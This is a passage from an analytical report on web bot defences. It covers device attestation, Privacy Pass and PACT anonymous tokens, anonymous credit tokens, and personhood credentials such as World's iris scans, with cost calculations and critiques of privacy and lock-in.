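In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) tested how well this worked for people. Most of the researchers were from Cloudflare, as were all 17 participants in their pilot, who used YubiKeys, a common brand of security key. Everyone passed, taking 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 25.0 seconds for hCaptcha's picture challenges. The researchers then opened a public demonstration that also accepted the fingerprint and face readers in phones and laptops. Successful visitors took 10.6 seconds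 on average, compared with 24.5 seconds for the hCaptcha challenges in Cloudflare's logs, some of which bots may have answered.

But only 919 of the 1,896 public sessions, or 48.5%, included a successful attempt. The main obstacle was the need for the right combination of hardware, operating system and browser. A MacBook's fingerprint reader, for example, worked in Safari but not in Chrome. Visitors had come from a blog post about the technology, so they probably knew more about it than most people. Some, though, may have clicked out of curiosity without owning a suitable device.

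A visitor who fails needs another way in, usually a puzzle. Failed attempts took 2.8 seconds on average. If everyone who failed then spent 24.5 seconds on hCaptcha, the average for all visitors would be about 19 seconds, a saving of 5 seconds instead of 14.

Of the 93 people who answered a survey afterwards, 75% said they were likely to use the test when they could, but only 60% felt confident that it preserved their privacy. Browser prompts may have added to the doubts, since Chrome asked whether the site could see the key's make and model, and Firefox warned that the request might affect the user's privacy. Cloudflare's researchers also developed a way to prove mathematically that a key is on an approved list without revealing its model. The proof took about 10 seconds to generate, which would use up most of the time saved.

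Cloudflare later extended the experiment to built-in fingerprint and face readers. Its documentation page *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood*, updated in August 2026, still describes the test. Cloudflare's Turnstile works without a security key.

### Apple's tokens and Google's abandoned standard

Apple introduced Private Access Tokens across its devices in 2022. A device that passes Apple's checks receives a limited batch of one-time tokens, which Apple's system renews. The browser can give a site one of these tokens in place of a solved CAPTCHA, without the visitor doing anything. The token shows only that the visit comes from an approved Apple device that hasn't used up its allowance, so the site can't tell which device it was or link two visits.

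Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in June 2026 that this system gets a lot right and has shown that limits of this kind are useful to sites. Its main criticism is that a token also certifies that the visitor's device is under Apple's control and runs only software that Apple allows. The privacy protection also depends on the party that vouches for the device not pooling its records with the party that issues the tokens, since together they could track users. Relying on this may be acceptable when Apple chooses the parties, but Mozilla considers it unsafe for a system that anyone could join.

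Google's 2023 proposal, Web Environment Integrity, went further. It would have given sites a signed statement about the visitor's browser as well as the operating system and device. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Doctorow (2026) reports the proposers' argument that it would put websites on an equal footing with apps. App makers can already learn a good deal about the phones their apps run on.

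Mozilla objected that users would lose control to whoever approved the devices and operating systems, and to each website, which could choose the browsers it accepted. Doctorow warned that sites could turn away people who block adverts or trackers. People who need higher contrast, or who have epilepsy that flashing images can trigger, may also depend on browser add-ons to read web pages.

Doctorow describes attestation as covering add-ons and settings, but Mozilla's account of the proposal mentions only the browser, operating system and device. Either way, ad blockers would have been at risk, because a site could accept only browsers that don't allow them. Sites would have had a reason to be careful, since refusing a popular browser would lose them customers. Refusing a new browser with a few thousand users would lose them very few, so Mozilla's fear that nobody could launch another browser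 seems better founded. Google abandoned the proposal the same year, after a public outcry.

### Scanning a code with a phone

Google returned to attestation with a narrower design. On 22 April 2026 it launched Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a set of fraud-prevention tools that includes reCAPTCHA. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a QR-code challenge for visits that look fraudulent. Google calls the challenge "AI-resistant" and says it designed it to make automated fraud "economically unviable", which means raising the cost of each pass, c/p, above what a pass is worth.

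According to Google Cloud's documentation, the browser shows a code and the visitor scans it with a phone. The phone runs the check in its trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from ordinary software. An Android user then presses "Confirm verification" and "Done", while an iPhone user presses only "Done". Someone already browsing on a phone gets a button instead of a code. The documentation doesn't list what information the phone sends about itself.

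An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, background software that Google supplies with its official version of Android. For iPhones, Google's documentation lists iOS 16 or later as the requirement, but its support page lists 15.0 or later for scanning a code, with instructions for people on versions 15.0 to 16.4 to install a reCAPTCHA app first.

The support page also calls the challenge experimental and "in Preview", Google's term for a feature on trial. The preview began on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*, which listed no general release as of late August. Zhen's launch post reports that Fraud Defense cut account takeovers by 51% on average, but that figure covers the whole platform and was published three months before the preview began.

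Visitors who can't use a phone can click buttons for the visual or audio challenge. For now those buttons undo most of the protection, because a bot can click them too and then solve the pictures with free software. (The hand-gesture test has the same weakness.) Google could remove the buttons, but that would shut out everyone without an approved phone.

### Phones without Google's software

Some people install a version of Android without Google's software on their phones, such as GrapheneOS, LineageOS or /e/OS, often to stop Google collecting data about them. In May, Holwerda (2026) reported a Reddit user's discovery of reCAPTCHA's Play services requirement in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*. The support page had been online since at least October 2025, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*.

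/e/OS comes with microG, free software that imitates Play services. It may fail attestation, which exists partly to detect imitations. The makers of LineageOS leave microG out because it requires the phone to accept a false software signature, which they consider a security risk. GrapheneOS users can install Google's own Play services, the software they were trying to avoid, as an ordinary app with no special privileges. The QR challenge seems to have worked that way at first.

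Phone apps that require attestation can lock out people who use alternative operating systems. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) collects cases involving Play Integrity, Google's attestation service for apps. In 2026, GrapheneOS users reported that Volkswagen's app no longer let them control their cars. The Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet also enforces the check, and in February 2025 users asked its developers to drop it. At the end of November 2026, GrapheneOS accused Google of using flawed checks to keep rival systems out of Google Wallet. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that about 35% of GrapheneOS's users are in North America, where they have few other ways to pay by phone.

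Volkswagen's support team replied that the app relies on "security-relevant system components and certified Android standards". A carmaker has some reason to care about the software that controls its cars. This argument is weaker for a website that only wants to keep out bots, because someone who uses GrapheneOS instead of Google's Android is still a person.

### Who approves the devices

Apple and Google make or license the software on nearly all smartphones, so a site that requires an approved phone lets them decide which phones to approve. Android Authority (2026) reported that GrapheneOS made this complaint about both companies in May. Google has the further advantage of running reCAPTCHA. Zhen says that its fraud data already protects more than 14 million domains, and existing reCAPTCHA customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically.

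The EFF article calls the QR challenge "every bit as bad" as the 2023 proposal. It notes that Google has lost three federal antitrust cases, and argues that a company with this record will use technical barriers to lock out competitors once it has them. The comparison overstates what the challenge does in 2026, because the earlier system could have applied to every visitor on every page, while the QR code is for suspicious visits and people can still choose a puzzle. The article's warning about the future is harder to dismiss. Software can already solve the puzzles, so a site that wants the QR code to provide real protection has to press Google to drop them, which would make the code compulsory for suspicious visits.

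Neither critic is neutral. EFF campaigns against this kind of lock-in, and Mozilla makes a browser that competes with Apple's and Google's and would need their approval. But that also means Mozilla knows how such a requirement would affect a smaller browser. It doesn't dispute the main argument for attestation, that hardware is hard to multiply.

### What a device adds to the price

Attackers can copy a program for free, but every extra phone costs money. How much this adds to the cost of a pass depends on how often one device may be used.

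Whalen and colleagues priced a YubiKey at $45 to $85 and a reCAPTCHA answer from a solving service at $0.003, so a $45 key costs as much as 15,000 answers. A machine pressing the key every five seconds would produce that many passes in less than a day, and later passes would cost almost nothing. Meunier had foreseen this and imagined a drinking bird, the toy that keeps dipping its beak, pressing the sensor, but replied that the bird would still be slower than a professional solving service. One key would be slower, but about 205 keys pressed at that rate, costing some $9,200, could match the largest service that Motoyama and colleagues studied in 2010, which handled up to 41 challenges a second. Whalen and colleagues accept that automating touch-only keys might be profitable.

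Cloudflare couldn't easily cap the number of passes per key, because the shared certificate that protects the owner's privacy also hides repeated use. Cloudflare can't tell whether one key was used 10,000 times or 10,000 keys were used once each. It could look at other evidence, such as the network address, or stop accepting a whole model or batch. An attacker who had bought hundreds of the blocked keys would lose the investment, but honest owners would also lose the use of theirs. Whalen and colleagues think this risk could deter attackers, but they left it to later research to test whether blocking works without too much harm to legitimate users.

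Apple's limited batches deal with the problem at an earlier stage, since the count happens when the device receives its tokens. If a device costs D, works for T days and may pass L times a day, the hardware adds

D / (L × T)

to the cost of each pass. The table assumes a second-hand phone that costs $50 and lasts a year. Both numbers are only examples.

| Passes allowed per day | Hardware cost per pass |
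|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 cents |
| 100 | 0.14 cents |
| 1,000 | 0.014 cents |
| No limit, one pass every five seconds | 0.0008 cents |

With these figures, the phone costs more per pass than a $0.003 CAPTCHA answer only if the limit is below about 46 passes a day. The limit has to be 13 or fewer to make a new account worth one cent unprofitable. Thirteen passes a day is plenty for someone signing up to websites, but could be too few if every news site and shop asked for a token on every visit. And if each site counts separately, an attacker can use the same phone on all of them and spread its cost across them.

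The defenders are right that hardware can make cheap, repetitive abuse far more expensive than proof of work can, if somebody enforces a low limit on each device. It does much less against profitable abuse. A tout who makes $20 a ticket recovers the price of a $50 phone with the third ticket.

The calculation also assumes that attackers buy their phones. As with proof of work for email, an attacker who could use other people's devices would pay nothing for hardware. Whalen and colleagues call it an open problem whether, and how far, attackers can forward attestation requests to another device.

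### The person behind the phone

Even a perfect attestation only describes a device and doesn't show whether a person is using it. A genuine phone can sit in a rack with hundreds of others and nobody in the room. Google's listed steps for its QR challenge include one or two presses on the screen but no fingerprint or face check. When the visitor is using a computer, the attested phone isn't the device doing the browsing, so its signature is no direct evidence of who or what is operating the browser.

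Google argues that attacks become harder to run at scale when they need a second device. In its Cloud documentation, it gives "click farms", where people solve challenges for pay, as one reason for the change. But a click farm could also employ people with phones. The extra cost would then depend on how often Google accepts verification from the same phone, and Google hasn't stated a limit in that documentation.

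Requiring a fingerprint would help somewhat. A machine can press a button, but in 2022 Whalen and colleagues knew of none that had imitated a fingerprint or face. They also acknowledged that attackers can pay a real person to take any test of this kind, as they did in the CAPTCHA trade of 2010.

An AI agent that runs in its user's own browser will pass attestation, because the user's laptop is genuine. The site's operator may want that if the agent is buying one ticket for one person. A limit per device would stop the agent from buying 5,000, without the operator having to work out whether a person or a program was clicking.

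Mozilla uses this to argue more broadly that a site can prevent mass abuse without knowing who its visitors are or what software they run, as long as it knows that none of them can exceed a rate limit, a cap on requests in a given time. The limit has to depend on something scarce, which could be a phone approved by Apple or Google but doesn't have to be. Email addresses and phone numbers are also somewhat scarce, an account in good standing takes work to maintain, and a paid subscription costs an attacker as much as anyone else.

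## Anonymous tokens that carry trust between sites

Someone who has paid for an account on one site for years is unlikely to be spamming another. If the first site shared this fact, the second could skip its own test. But sharing a name, or even a number that stayed the same between visits, would let the two sites track that person. An anonymous token avoids this because it is a cryptographic voucher that a site can check without learning who the issuer gave it to.

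### Tor users and their CAPTCHAs

Privacy Pass, the best-known system of this kind, began as a way to help people who browse through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers. Tor traffic reaches websites from a small number of network addresses, so one spammer can give everyone who shares an address a bad reputation. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) report in *Privacy Pass* that in late 2017 Cloudflare challenged 17% of requests that came through Tor, compared with 1.04% of all requests. Some of the challenged requests came from scrapers that would never have solved a CAPTCHA, but honest users had to solve them repeatedly.

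Solving a Cloudflare CAPTCHA gave the browser a cookie that worked only on that site. A single cookie for every site Cloudflare protects would have spared people repeated CAPTCHAs, but it would also have let Cloudflare connect all of a person's visits, which Tor users were trying to prevent. Some pages also loaded without their layout, because the file that described it was at another address behind its own CAPTCHA, which the visitor never saw and so couldn't solve.

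Privacy Pass came out as a browser extension in November 2017. Solving one CAPTCHA gave the browser 30 tokens, and the extension used one whenever Cloudflare would otherwise have shown another CAPTCHA. About 12,000 people installed it in the first three weeks.

### A blind signature with small numbers

The tokens build on the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s for untraceable digital cash. The issuer signs something it can't see, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

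In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes n = 33 and a public exponent, 3, and keeps a private exponent, 7, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by 33. Raising a number to the power 7 and then cubing the result gives back the original number. The issuer therefore signs a message by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

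1. The visitor's browser picks a message, 5, and a random factor, 2, to hide it with. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the visitor has solved the CAPTCHA and signs what it received. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28, so it returns 28.
3. The browser removes the factor. The issuer has in effect calculated 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves 2, so 28 is the signature on 5 multiplied by 2. Dividing by 2 gives 14.
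4. Later, the browser shows another site the message 5 and the signature 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer saw 7 and 28. It never saw the message 5, the factor 2 or the finished signature 14, so it can't recognise the token when a site reports it. It also can't work out the message from its records, however much computing power it has. The 7 fits 20 different messages equally well, each with its own factor. For example, a message of 10 hidden with the factor 16 would also have produced 7.

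With n = 33, anyone could work out the private exponent by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real systems use an n of several hundred digits. They also require the message to have a special form, since otherwise a cheat could choose 14 as the signature, cube it modulo 33 to get 5, and present 5 as the signed message. Anyone can copy a pair of numbers, so the site has to keep a list of used tokens.

The 2018 system used a faster relative of this scheme. The browser hides a value T by raising it to a secret power r, the issuer raises the result to its own secret power k, and the browser then undoes r:

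T → Tʳ → Tʳᵏ → Tᵏ.

Only the issuer can check such a token, because checking it requires k. An issuer could still track visitors by using a different k for each one and seeing which key matched a token. Privacy Pass therefore makes the issuer commit publicly to one key and prove that it used that key for the whole batch. In the researchers' benchmarks, the browser needed nearly six seconds of computation to obtain 30 tokens and about 0.06 seconds to spend one.

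Even with sound cryptography, tokens provide little anonymity when few people hold them. If only five people have collected tokens since the issuer last changed its key, anyone who redeems one must be among those five.

### Thirty passes for one CAPTCHA

A bot that solves a CAPTCHA gets 30 tokens too. With N tokens per solved CAPTCHA, the cost of a pass falls from c/p to

c / (p × N).

If a solving service charges $0.003 per answer and each answer yields 30 tokens, a token costs a hundredth of a cent. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might hoard tokens, but consider the risk manageable because Cloudflare signed at most 100 at a time, so a million tokens would take at least 10,000 solved CAPTCHAs. At the same price, those would cost $30. Their other safeguard, changing the issuer's key every three or four days and no longer accepting the old one, is probably more useful because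 hoarded tokens would soon become worthless.

So Privacy Pass spares honest people most of their CAPTCHAs, but a token is never better evidence than the test behind it.

### The 2024 standard and its limits

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general version in June 2024. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work between an attester, which checks something about the visitor, and an issuer, which signs the tokens. The attester might check a CAPTCHA answer, the device's hardware or whether the visitor has a valid account. If separate companies do the two jobs, the attester may know who the visitor is but doesn't learn which site requested the token. The site sees a valid token but not the account behind it. As with Apple's tokens, this protection fails if the companies pool their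 records.

The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* defines one kind of token that only the issuer can check and another that anybody can check. The second kind uses Chaum's type of blind signature.

Apple's Private Access Tokens use Privacy Pass. According to Mozilla, Apple also uses it for services that hide a user's activity from Apple itself, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. In each case, a few parties agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them. An open system, in which any site could issue tokens to its visitors, has several problems.

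Anonymous tokens are hard to revoke. Suppose a site gives a visitor 30 tokens and then catches that visitor posting spam. The site can't cancel the remaining tokens because it can't tell which ones they are. It can change its key, but that cancels everyone's tokens. The same problem occurs on a larger scale if criminals find a way to fool one of an issuer's attesters. Sites can't distinguish the bad tokens from the good ones, so they have to stop trusting that issuer until somebody fixes the fault.

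Having many issuers also harms privacy. A token from a local newspaper or a dating site shows that the visitor has been there. A site that requests tokens from 20 issuers gets 20 yes-or-no answers. These have about a million possible combinations, enough to single out many people. The standard therefore advises browsers to limit the number of issuers, but acknowledges that this concentrates power in the few that remain.

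Fair access also lowers a token's value. The standard suggests accepting solved CAPTCHAs so that people without an approved device aren't shut out, but a token is then only as hard to get as the easier of the two checks. This was a reasonable compromise while CAPTCHAs still worked, but software can now solve them.

### Rate limits and scarcity

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a more ambitious design, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the online shopping company Shopify. PACT would allow many issuers without revealing which one a visitor had used.

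PACT is based on Mozilla's argument that a site needs only a rate limit tied to something scarce. A limit of 100 requests a day is useless if an attacker can appear to be a new visitor by deleting a cookie, because 10,000 such identities allow a million requests a day.

The table compares three kinds of scarcity. The prices are only examples, and each source allows 100 visits a day.

| Source of scarcity | Price to an attacker | Cost per visit |
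|---|---|---|
| Email account bought in bulk, lasts a month | 1 cent | 0.0003 cents |
| Subscription to a VPN for a month | $5 | 0.17 cents |
| Second-hand phone, lasts a year | $50 | 0.14 cents |

By these figures, requiring a subscription limits an attacker about as much as requiring a phone, and nobody has to approve the visitor's software. An email account is hundreds of times cheaper.

Mozilla's main example is a VPN, a service that sends its customers' traffic through its own servers. Many sites block VPN customers or set them CAPTCHAs because they share addresses, as Tor users do. The VPN company knows that each customer has paid. If it could vouch for each customer separately, a site could limit them individually without identifying them or blocking them all for one person's abuse.

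### How PACT would work

In PACT, a company that vouches for people in this way is called an Anchor. It could be any site with a record of something scarce that its visitors have, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. While the customer uses the Anchor's site, the browser collects a batch of Endorsements, which are anonymous Privacy Pass-type tokens.

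Suppose the customer then visits a newspaper. A Moderator, usually the newspaper itself but possibly a company that serves many sites, handles the newspaper's rate limits. The Moderator has a list of Anchors it trusts. The browser gives the Moderator an Endorsement and receives a Credential, which records how much access the visitor has left. From then on the browser shows the Credential, and the Moderator raises or lowers the allowance based on the visitor's behaviour. All this would happen in the background.

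PACT separates the Endorsement from the Credential because an Endorsement has to pass between sites that may be unrelated, while the Credential has to change with the visitor's behaviour and so stays with the one Moderator that maintains it.

To protect privacy, the browser would prove mathematically that the Endorsement came from an Anchor on the Moderator's list, without revealing which one. Mozilla calls this issuer blinding. General-purpose methods for such proofs are often slow, but Mozilla expects methods designed for these tokens to be considerably faster.

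Each site may name only one Moderator. Otherwise a site could ask many Moderators for Credentials and use the answers as a fingerprint, as with the 20 issuers. The aim is for a site to learn little more than whether the visitor is within its limit.

Someone without a suitable Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA, creating an account or logging in through another company. Mozilla presents this as a safeguard, since nobody would be worse off than today. But software can now solve CAPTCHAs, so it could get a Credential this way too. The Moderator could presumably give these visitors a smaller allowance, since it would know how they got their Credentials.

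### A balance that the site can change but not see

A Moderator has to adjust a visitor's allowance without using it to recognise them. Mozilla proposes to build this on a scheme that *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes in full. For example, a browser's credential might hold 20 credits and use one for each page.

1. The browser reveals the credential's serial number, which it chose itself and which the site has never seen. It also proves that the credential is genuine and holds at least one credit, without showing the balance.
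2. The site checks that nobody has used this serial number before and adds it to a list.
3. The site signs a new credential for the remaining 19 credits. The new credential has a new serial number, which the site can't see.

The site learns that a visitor spent one credit. It can't tell whether that person had 20 or 2,000, or whether the same person loaded another page a minute earlier. As Mozilla describes it, a site could also add credits for visitors who behave well, without seeing the total.

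This lets a site revoke one visitor's access without affecting anyone else's. If it catches the visitor posting spam, it keeps the old credential and doesn't sign a new one.

In *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) point out another benefit, which is that each credential supports only one request at a time, because the browser can't spend again until it has received the new credential. If an attacker copies a credential to 1,000 machines, the first machine to use it makes the other 999 copies worthless. A competing design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, is more convenient because a visitor can use one credential many times in parallel, but it lacks this check on copying.

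Because of the refund step, a visitor may lose all 20 credits if the connection drops after the browser has spent a credential. A site can keep its replies for a while so that the browser can request them again, but once the site deletes them, the visitor has to start over with a new credential.

### An agent with its user's allowance

PACT would treat an AI agent much like any other visitor. The agent could carry its user's Credential and draw on the same allowance. If it behaved badly, the user would lose some access. An agent that tried to buy 5,000 tickets would soon run out of credits, much as it would hit a per-device limit.

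The company that runs an agent could also act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. Each site would decide whether to accept that Anchor. But issuer blinding hides which Anchor vouched, so a Moderator that accepted the company couldn't give the company's agents a smaller starting allowance than it gives people.

According to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Cloudflare and Google were already exploring the credit tokens as a way to limit AI agents.

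The PACT design that Mozilla describes can't prove that a human is involved at the time, because an agent can hold a Credential and the person behind it may be asleep. Cloudflare, however, says in its announcement that sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" will issue the tokens, and that browsers can use them "to prove that a human is in the loop". PACT also doesn't limit each person to one allowance. Somebody with a VPN, a newspaper subscription and three email accounts could collect Endorsements from all of them, and a Moderator couldn't tell that the resulting Credentials belonged to the same visitor. Showing that someone is a real and distinct person would take a different kind of credential.

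### What its designers have not solved

Issuer blinding protects visitors by hiding which Anchor vouched for them, so the Moderator has to give every endorsed newcomer the same starting allowance. Mozilla says that in practice the weakest Anchor on the list determines how large that allowance can be. The email accounts in the table cost one cent each, so the Moderator could allow only three visits per account if each visit is to cost an attacker at least as much as a $0.003 CAPTCHA answer. Customers of the VPN would also start with three visits.

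Allowances can grow later, so the low starting allowance would matter most to people on their first visit. An attacker's bots could presumably earn larger allowances too, by browsing harmlessly for a while first. A Moderator could instead drop the email providers from its list, but then people who have only an email account would have to solve CAPTCHAs again.

Moderators also need a way to judge Anchors. An Anchor might be careless or sell Endorsements to anyone who paid, and the Moderator would know only that abuse was coming from some Anchor on its list. Mozilla suggests a scheme in which browsers send encrypted reports that reveal totals but no individual answers. In the simplest version, a browser that wants to report a 1 for its Anchor splits it into two random-looking numbers, say 64 and −63, and sends each to a different server. Neither server can read the report, but if both add up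 everything they receive and combine the sums, they get the correct total. The Moderator could then see which Anchors had vouched for a suspicious amount of abuse.

A new Anchor with few users would take a long time to build a record. Mozilla warns that without good information, sites will tend to trust only a few established Anchors, which could become the kind of gatekeepers PACT is supposed to avoid.

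Moderators could become gatekeepers too. When one Moderator covers many sites, a visitor's behaviour on one site can improve or reduce their access to all of them. Somebody wrongly judged to be a bot would therefore have reduced access to every site the Moderator covers. Mozilla replies that sites can already build this with a shared account system, and that any site could switch Moderators without a dominant company's permission. That is true, but sites could also have left reCAPTCHA at any time, and most didn't. Cloudflare and Google, which both help to design PACT, already sell bot protection to a large part of the web and would be obvious choices as Moderators.

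### A new gate

Claburn (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with big browsers*, described PACT as a way for websites to separate desirable traffic from undesirable. CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026), a Chinese report that appears to translate the article, says this division fits poorly with an open internet. People may have to negotiate with publishers before their browser or software counts as worthy of "personhood", a term the announcement doesn't define. The report also considers Cloudflare's promise of no loss of privacy overstated, because sites could still track visitors by all the existing methods. But it notes that the Google and Mozilla developers didn't seem to want to exclude particular devices or browsers in earlier technical discussions.

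Some harmless visitors would have no Anchor. A library's web archive doesn't subscribe to a VPN, and neither does a researcher's script that measures page load times. Tor users, whom Privacy Pass was originally designed to help, often avoid having accounts. They could still fall back on a CAPTCHA, but only while sites kept offering one. Once most visitors had Endorsements, a site would lose little by turning the rest away.

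People would probably also sell Endorsements. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many people collect tokens and pass them to one user who spends them all. The CAPTCHA trade of 2010 paid people to type letters, and a similar trade could pay them for their Endorsements. An attacker would then pay whatever people charged for Endorsements they weren't using, which might be much less than the price of the subscriptions behind them. Anchors could keep the price of Endorsements up by issuing few per person, and Mozilla says they shouldn't be easy to accumulate.

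### Where PACT stood in December 2026

PACT slightly predates the announcement. Google's Trouton (2025) proposed it for discussion in a W3C group on online fraud in December 2025, after Mozilla's Dennis Jackson posted about it. Schlesinger (2026), also of Google, then invited the group to a three-day workshop at Cloudflare's London office in May 2026 to settle open questions. The IETF's Privacy Pass group set aside 15 minutes on its agenda for an update on the workshop (IETF, 2026).

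On 6 July, two weeks after the announcement, authors from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare posted a draft specification at the IETF, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). It uses the same roles as PACT. It defines two ways for a visitor to prove that a trusted Anchor has vouched for them without revealing which Anchor, and three ways for a Moderator to issue and update a visitor's record without being able to link visits.

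*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed on 31 July that nobody could use PACT, and it does not seem to have launched by early December. Mozilla itself says that many details are unsettled and that the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. Nobody has published a trial showing how much abuse PACT would stop, or how many ordinary visitors would have an Endorsement that sites accept. The July draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless it is renewed.

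## Proving personhood and identifying agents

CAPTCHAs and risk scores try to tell people from programs, but by late 2026 a site often needed to know more than that to decide whom to let in. A restaurant may want a booking made by a customer's AI agent, but a CAPTCHA that worked perfectly would block the agent. It would also admit fifty people hired by a tout to buy tickets by hand, even though the box office would like to refuse them all.

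Two kinds of system try to give sites more useful information about a visit. A personhood credential shows that a real and distinct person is behind the visit, even if software is doing the clicking. A signed request shows which company runs the agent that sent it.

### How much traffic is automated

Cloudflare calculated its June 2026 figure of 57.4% automated requests by estimating how likely each request was to be automated and counting those above a cut-off. The security company Imperva estimated from traffic to its customers' sites that 51% of all web traffic in 2024 was automated, and classed 37% as harmful. The two companies have different customers and count different things, so the figures don't show a rise from 51% to 57%.

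Both also count requests rather than visitors. If a thousand people open seven pages each and one crawler copies 9,400, about 57% of the requests are automated, although only one of the 1,001 visitors is a bot.

Neither figure shows how much of this traffic comes from bots acting on people's behalf. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare reported that page requests made by AI companies' bots in response to users grew more than fifteenfold during the year, though from a small base. An agent that works in its user's own browser may well be counted as a person in all these statistics.

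### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known proposal. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography, however well it imitates people online. An issuer could therefore check people offline, or against a document that required an offline check, and give them a credential to use online.

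The proposal has two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential.
- Nobody can link a person's uses of it. Each site sees a different pseudonym, and the sites and the issuer can't connect these even if they pool their records.

Apple's tokens offer weaker protection, because they rely on the companies involved not pooling theirs.

The requirements seem to conflict, since a site has to recognise a returning person without being able to identify them. A hash can resolve this. The person's phone holds a secret number s and calculates

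pseudonym = H(s, name of the site).

A person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can refuse them a second account or keep them out after a ban. They get a completely different pseudonym on another site. Their phone also proves mathematically that the pseudonym belongs to somebody on the issuer's list, without revealing who. World ID, the largest system of this kind, has used a design like this.

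The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a site accepts credentials from four issuers, one person can open four accounts, which is still a far tighter limit than most sites have now. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers despite this, because a single one would have great power over who can take part online. They also worry about people who can't get a credential, and about people who stop speaking freely because they don't trust the promise of anonymity.

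### World's iris scans

World, which the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, enrols people with a metal sphere called the Orb. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human before World issues an ID. Software turns the iris pictures into a code and compares it with the codes of everybody already enrolled, and the person counts as new if none is close enough.

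This comparison has to be extremely accurate. If two people's codes match by accident with probability f, and N people have already enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly rejects a newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly matching a newcomer to any given enrolled person, it turns away 1.2% of newcomers as duplicates when 12 million people are enrolled, and 63% when a billion are. To keep that rate to 0.1% with a billion enrolled, the chance of a false match would have to be one in a trillion. World chose irises because they vary far more between people than faces do.

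World had verified about 12 million people by the middle of 2025, or roughly one person in 700 worldwide. In October 2026 it made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, but "Proof of Human", the strongest of the app's three kinds of proof, still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). A site with customers worldwide therefore can't require Proof of Human.

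Businesses could require it of their staff and clients sooner. That month World launched a way for people on Zoom calls to prove that they aren't deepfakes, and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey points out that some of the first firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's digital currency, WLD. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of wider demand.

World also gave WLD to many of the people it scanned, and this has been one of its main problems with regulators.

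| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Temporary ban on collecting data |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Order to stop scanning faces and irises |
| Bavaria, for the EU | December 2024 | Order to let people delete their data properly |
| Brazil | January 2025 | Ban on paying people for scans |
| Kenya | May 2025 | High Court order to delete the data collected there |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Order to stop operating |
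| Thailand | November 2025 | Order to stop and to delete 1.2 million people's scans |

The authorities in Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines objected that people who need the money can't freely consent to a scan. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also thought World collected too much data and kept it too long. These objections concern how World enrols people, so they would apply much less to a credential based on a passport the holder already had, although many people have no passport.

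### Selling, lending and delegating a credential

An Orb can establish that somebody enrolled once, but not that the same person is using the credential a year later. In May 2023 the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported a black market in which verified World accounts cost $30 or less.

Even if people sell their credentials, credentials limit fake accounts much better than CAPTCHAs that people are paid to solve. In 2010, a worker at a solving service could answer thousands of challenges for one site. A person with a credential can open only one account per site, so 10,000 fake accounts require 10,000 people's credentials. At $30 each, the credentials cost $300,000, while the accounts are worth $100 if each is worth one cent.

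The privacy protection weakens this calculation. Sites can't compare pseudonyms, so a buyer can use the same credential on all of them. If it costs R and the buyer uses it on S sites, each account costs

R / S.

A $30 credential costs one cent per account once the buyer has used it on 3,000 sites.

Ticket touts would also find it worthwhile to buy credentials. Suppose a box office allows one ticket per credential for each concert. A tout buys 5,000 credentials for $150,000 and makes $20 on each ticket, or $100,000 per concert. The tout loses $50,000 on the first concert but can reuse the credentials, and is $50,000 ahead after the second.

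An issuer can make credentials expire, so that people who buy them have to keep paying, or ask for a new face check each time one is used. The face check stops a thief who has only the phone. It doesn't stop a willing seller, who can look into the camera for a fee, but a ticket tout then has to pay somebody for every ticket.

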